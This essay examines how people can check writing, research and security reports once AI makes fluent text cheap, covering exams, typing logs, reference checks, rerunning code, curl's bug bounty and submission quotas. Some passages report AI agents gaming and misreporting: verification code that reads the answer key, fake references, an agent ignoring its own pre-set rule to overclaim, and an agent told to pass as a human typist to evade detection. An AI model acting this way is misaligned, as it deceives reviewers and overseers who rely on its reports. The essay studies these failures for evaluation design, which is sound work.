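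All these checks identify the sender, but they don't show that the sender is honest. A real company can still use its own domain to lie about its product.

### Watching people do the work

An examiner who asks a student to explain an essay or program learns something the finished work may not show. In *Explain Your Code*, the quality of students' programs was unrelated to how well they explained them.

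Oral exams mainly require time. A 15-minute exam for each of that study's 216 students would take one examiner 54 hours. Examining a random one in five would take about 11 hours. Most of the work would go unverified, but a student who handed in a chatbot's program would have a 20% chance of having to explain it.

Short exams are also imprecise. If one exam has a reliability of r, the average of k similar exams has a reliability of

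kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For example, if a single 15-minute exam has a reliability of 0.5, two exams have a combined reliability of 0.67 and four have 0.8. Giving every student four exams would take 216 hours.

In hiring, how the employer observes candidates matters a great deal. In a 2022 reanalysis of decades of research, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews, which ask every candidate the same questions, correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.33 for work samples and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. An employer who replaces cover letters with informal chats may therefore gain little. Candidates can also read a language model's answers from the screen during a video interview.

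A paid trial on real work is harder to fake, at least if the employer can see who does it. On Freelancer.com, a small first job can serve as a trial. A trial week for a permanent job excludes many people who already have a job or look after children.

Speaking under observation is hard for people who stammer or become very anxious. It can also bring back a penalty that AI editing had removed, since research covered earlier found that speakers with foreign accents seemed less competent in job interviews. A supervised written test hides the accent, but candidates again lose marks for spelling unless the examiner ignores spelling errors or allows a spell-checker.

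### Records of how a text was written

A teacher can ask for a record of the writing instead of watching the writer. *HUMANLY* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that logs typing, deletions, pasting and use of a built-in AI assistant. The program then issues a signed certificate and lets a reader replay the session. This can help second-language writers in particular, because they can use the log to show that they wrote the draft themselves and used AI only to polish it.

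The program also estimates whether a person or software did the typing. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 17 texts typed by people and 20 typed by an AI agent that controlled the browser. In some sessions, they told the agent to behave like a human. The program caught 17 of the 20 agent sessions and wrongly flagged none of the human ones. But 17 human sessions are too few to show that the program is safe to use on thousands of students. If it wrongly flagged 16% of human writers, it would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 17.

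A student can also get an essay from a chatbot on their phone and type it in by hand. A person has then done the typing, and Zhu and colleagues accept that a certificate can't rule this out. At 40 words a minute, retyping a 1,500-word essay takes about 38 minutes, and adding some false starts and corrections takes longer. Having to do this may put off the laziest cheats, but it still takes much less time than writing the essay.

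Honest writers have to give up some privacy to get a certificate. In a survey of 30 writers and 30 readers, the readers rated the certificates 4.36 out of 5 for fairness and trust. The writers answered different questions and gave an average rating of 3.73, and some were uneasy about the detailed recording. People who draft on paper or in another program have no record to show. Zhu and colleagues recommend using certificates to help people review a text, not as automatic verdicts. For instance, a teacher could ask a student why they cut a particular paragraph.

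Watermarks also help identify a text's origin. A developer can make a model favor certain words in a hidden pattern that software can detect. This works only for models that have a watermark, so a fraudster can choose another model or write the lie by hand. Signed labels that record where a file came from have a similar weakness, because a sender can often remove them. Even a perfect label would not show whether a text is true, since people can lie without AI and AI-written text can be accurate. Honest people who keep the label may lose credibility, as the public health messages did in *The disclosure dilemma*.

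### Claims that readers can check

Looking up references takes little effort, and plausible writing can't defeat the check, because a language model can't put a nonexistent article into a journal's archive. The check catches some systems very often. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) tested AI agents that write research papers. The worst of them, Kimi Code, had a 72% rate of fake references, which included real works with wrong details. Its papers also didn't match their own code or results 77% of the time.

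Bichler and Gopal point out that weak papers now come with citations that pass automated checks, so references are becoming less useful as evidence. Somebody still has to read the cited work to see whether it supports the claim.

Readers can check some statistics with simple arithmetic. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave whole-number ratings averaging 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 is impossible. This check catches typing errors and careless inventions, but not a fraudster who has a model invent 28 ratings and then averages them.

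Rerunning a study's code can reveal much more than reading its text. Bichler and Gopal cite a 2026 experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, *A society of AI scientists*, in which 936 AI agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and founded a journal to review them. Referees that read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions. That is a likelihood ratio of 1.1, so an objection was almost no evidence that a draft was still flawed. With only 16 drafts of each kind, the test could have missed a moderate ability to tell them apart.

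*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the referees raised the same objection to the corrected drafts because those drafts disclosed the limitation. The journal's editor, also an AI agent, concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". Honest authors therefore got little credit for disclosing limitations, much as AI reviewers gave hedged papers lower scores in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues.

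Running the criticisms as code separated the serious ones from the rest. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data:

| Criticism | Tested | Overturned the main conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

An editor who trusted the referees' labels would have acted on 79 major criticisms that did not overturn the main conclusion and dismissed 24 minor ones that did.

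Reading the code also helped. While the referees were unavailable, the agent editor inspected three waiting submissions and found that the code in each didn't match the claims. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers had looked them up in the answer key. The text-only reviews had cost only $52.65 for all 1,408, or less than 4 cents each.

AI reviews based on text can still be useful. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found them better than well-paid experts' reviews on every measure they could construct. But a reviewer who reads only the manuscript, whether AI or human, can't find a fault that is visible only in the code.

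### Correct numbers, wrong conclusions

A study can mislead even if its results can be reproduced. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five AI-written drafts and reproduced the reported numbers in all five. But one abstract presented an improvement without mentioning that control tests, including one with scrambled inputs, had produced equally large changes. The AI agent had written a rule for such cases before seeing the results but didn't apply it. It withdrew the claim after the review.

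Maier describes a similar weakness in the 936 agents' work. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof of no effect. A small study can easily miss a real effect, and rerunning the study won't correct this mistake.

Reviewers can do these checks only if they get more than the finished paper. Carnegie Mellon researchers found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-generated papers, and EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* presents this as evidence that checking only final manuscripts has limits. But hospitals often can't publish patients' records, and historians may have no code to share. If reviewers trusted only work they could rerun, both would be at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to honesty.

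People who audit research need to share their work too. *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* (Kelkar, 2026) describes an anonymous author who had AI agents audit the research of the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The auditor published a list of problems but no code or data, so readers couldn't check the audit.

### Security reports at curl

For several years, curl paid people who found security flaws. The maintainers used to confirm more than 15% of reports as real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5% as large numbers of AI-written reports arrived. One report in Stenberg's slides named a function that didn't exist and included invented output from a debugging tool. According to LWN, banning people didn't work well because they could open a new account the next day. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

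The reports then improved. By April, the confirmed rate was back to 15–16%, although reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). By October, invented reports had almost disappeared. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent.

Many reports now include a reproducer, which is code or a set of steps that triggers the fault. Making one used to be complicated work for reporters, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". It is still a good signal because when a maintainer runs it, a fault that doesn't exist won't appear. A signal can therefore be easy for honest senders to produce and still work, if dishonest senders can't produce it. Reproducers may not explain the whole improvement, however, since AI models were also getting better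 and curl had just stopped paying for reports.

In November 2026, a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities with reproducers. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports what the maintainers decided:

| Verdict | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Security vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings identified a real problem. The reproducers helped show that something was wrong, but not that it threatened anyone's security. The maintainers had also recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, so the 11% confirmation rate isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

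Bichler and Gopal make the same distinction for journals, between validating a result as correct and endorsing it as significant. At curl, people still judge significance. Stenberg estimates that each report takes hours to days to assess, and about ten arrived every day during one week in October. Most were also far too long. A reproducer protects maintainers from invented faults but not from large numbers of trivial ones.

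### Deposits

A deposit makes bad reports expensive for the people who send them. Suppose a project pays a reward R for each real vulnerability and keeps a deposit D when a report is wrong. If a reporter is right with probability p, sending a report pays only if

pR > (1 − p)D.

In a hypothetical example, someone who forwards unchecked AI output might be right 2% of the time. If the reward is $500, an $11 deposit that is lost when a report is wrong is enough to make this unprofitable on average. A careful reporter who is right half the time would still make more than $240 per report on average, even if they use the same language model.

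Eleven dollars means more to a student in a poor country than to a security company, and even careful reporters sometimes lose it. Volunteers would also have to handle international payments and disputes. Reporters have to trust the project, because it decides who gets their money back.

Curl instead removed the reward, which took away one reason to send junk but also took income from honest researchers. Reports later arrived faster than ever, so money can't have been the only motive.

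### Submission limits

A limit on submissions makes people choose what to submit. Since October 2026, arXiv has accepted no more than two papers a month from each submitter. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and needs time to improve its moderation. Curl similarly lets each contributor have only two proposed code changes open at once, whether or not they used AI.

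Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, models what an author does under such a limit. The author has M papers, may submit K of them, and picks the best. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average quality of the submitted papers is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

Without a limit, the average would be 0.5. With a limit of two, it rises as authors write more:

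| Papers available | Average quality of the two submitted |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.93 |

This assumes that authors can tell which of their papers are best. Lawford cites some evidence that they can. In a study of a machine learning conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did.

A limit on submissions per author doesn't separate good authors from bad ones. If the limit is two, someone with twenty worthless papers can still submit two, while someone with five excellent papers has to hold three back. A fee would let the second author submit all five, but it would also favor authors with money. In Lawford's simplest case, with ten papers per author and a limit of two, the limit brings in better papers on average than a fee that produces the same number of submissions, unless authors are almost equally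 sensitive to price. As authors produce more papers, the fee needed to hold submissions down rises until some authors can't afford to submit at all.

The arXiv limit is easy to get around because it applies only to the person who submits the paper. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects co-authors in large collaborations to take turns submitting. arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions per day rose by less than 1% from September, below the recent trend of about 3% a month, but one month is too little to show whether the limit worked.

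### Track records and scored confidence

A good track record is hard to fake with a language model if other people have checked the results. Stenberg (2026) reports in *A curl audit by Aisle* that engineers at the security company Aisle, who use AI tools, have found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person. A maintainer therefore has good reason to read their next report first.

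Track records can still mislead. People buy fake reviews and existing accounts, and a seller can behave well on small orders before cheating on a large one. A record also helps only if people can't easily abandon a bad one by opening a new account.

People can build a more precise record by stating how sure they are as a probability. The Brier score for one prediction is

(p − outcome)²

where p is the stated probability, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The average over many predictions shows how good they were, with lower scores being better.

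Lawford cites a survey in which authors at a computer science conference gave their papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 25%. Suppose 100 authors had each said 70% and 25 of them had been accepted. The table compares their score with the scores for two other answers.

| Stated chance | Score for each of 25 accepted papers | Score for each of 75 rejected papers | Average |
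| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

The overconfident authors score worse than if they had all said 50%. Bluffing doesn't help, because someone who believes the chance is q and states p expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², where lower is better, and this is lowest when p equals q. Unlike a confident tone, a confident number hurts a writer's score whenever they are wrong. Honest doubt also no longer looks like weakness, since a well-judged 25% scores better than a badly judged 70%.

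Prediction scores are comparable only when people answer similar questions, because anyone can score well by predicting the obvious. Separating skill from luck also takes many predictions, and their outcomes may not be known for years. Claims that nobody will ever settle, such as whether an essay is profound, cannot be scored.

### Do these signals shut out newcomers?

AI has made fluent writing easy to produce, which has helped many people whose writing used to hold them back. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which AI made people more productive at writing tasks, and less skilled workers gained the most. If evaluators respond by trusting only established names, these people may lose what they gained. Employers on Freelancer.com have already given more weight to past reviews, which newcomers don't have.

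The objection is strongest against pedigree, such as a famous university or employer. Pedigree may be some evidence of ability, but it also reflects money and place of birth, and a newcomer can't acquire it by doing the present job well. A record of past work is fairer because people can earn it, though someone has to give them a first chance.

It is much weaker against work that the receiver can check. Curl's maintainers can run a stranger's reproducer without knowing the person's school, country or level of English. An employer can grade a work sample with the name removed. This is better for second-language writers than being judged on clean prose, as they were before, because misspellings in a bug report don't stop the reproducer from working.

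Checking takes the receiver's time, while looking up a reputation takes almost none. An employer with 60 applications who spends ten minutes testing each one needs ten hours, but can sort them by rating in a minute. Busy evaluators will therefore be tempted to rely on reputation even when a fairer signal is available. In Bichler and Gopal's model of journals, a stricter policy can encourage more substantive work and make acceptance more credible, but also lead fewer genuine authors to submit.

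One remedy is to reserve some tests for people without a record. Suppose 45 of the 60 applicants are newcomers and the employer has two hours, enough for 12 tests. If the employer tests only the highest-rated applicants, newcomers have no chance. If six of the tests go to randomly chosen newcomers, each newcomer has about a 13% chance of being tested. The employer may then miss a good established applicant, but any newcomer who gets the job and does it well has a record to show the next employer.
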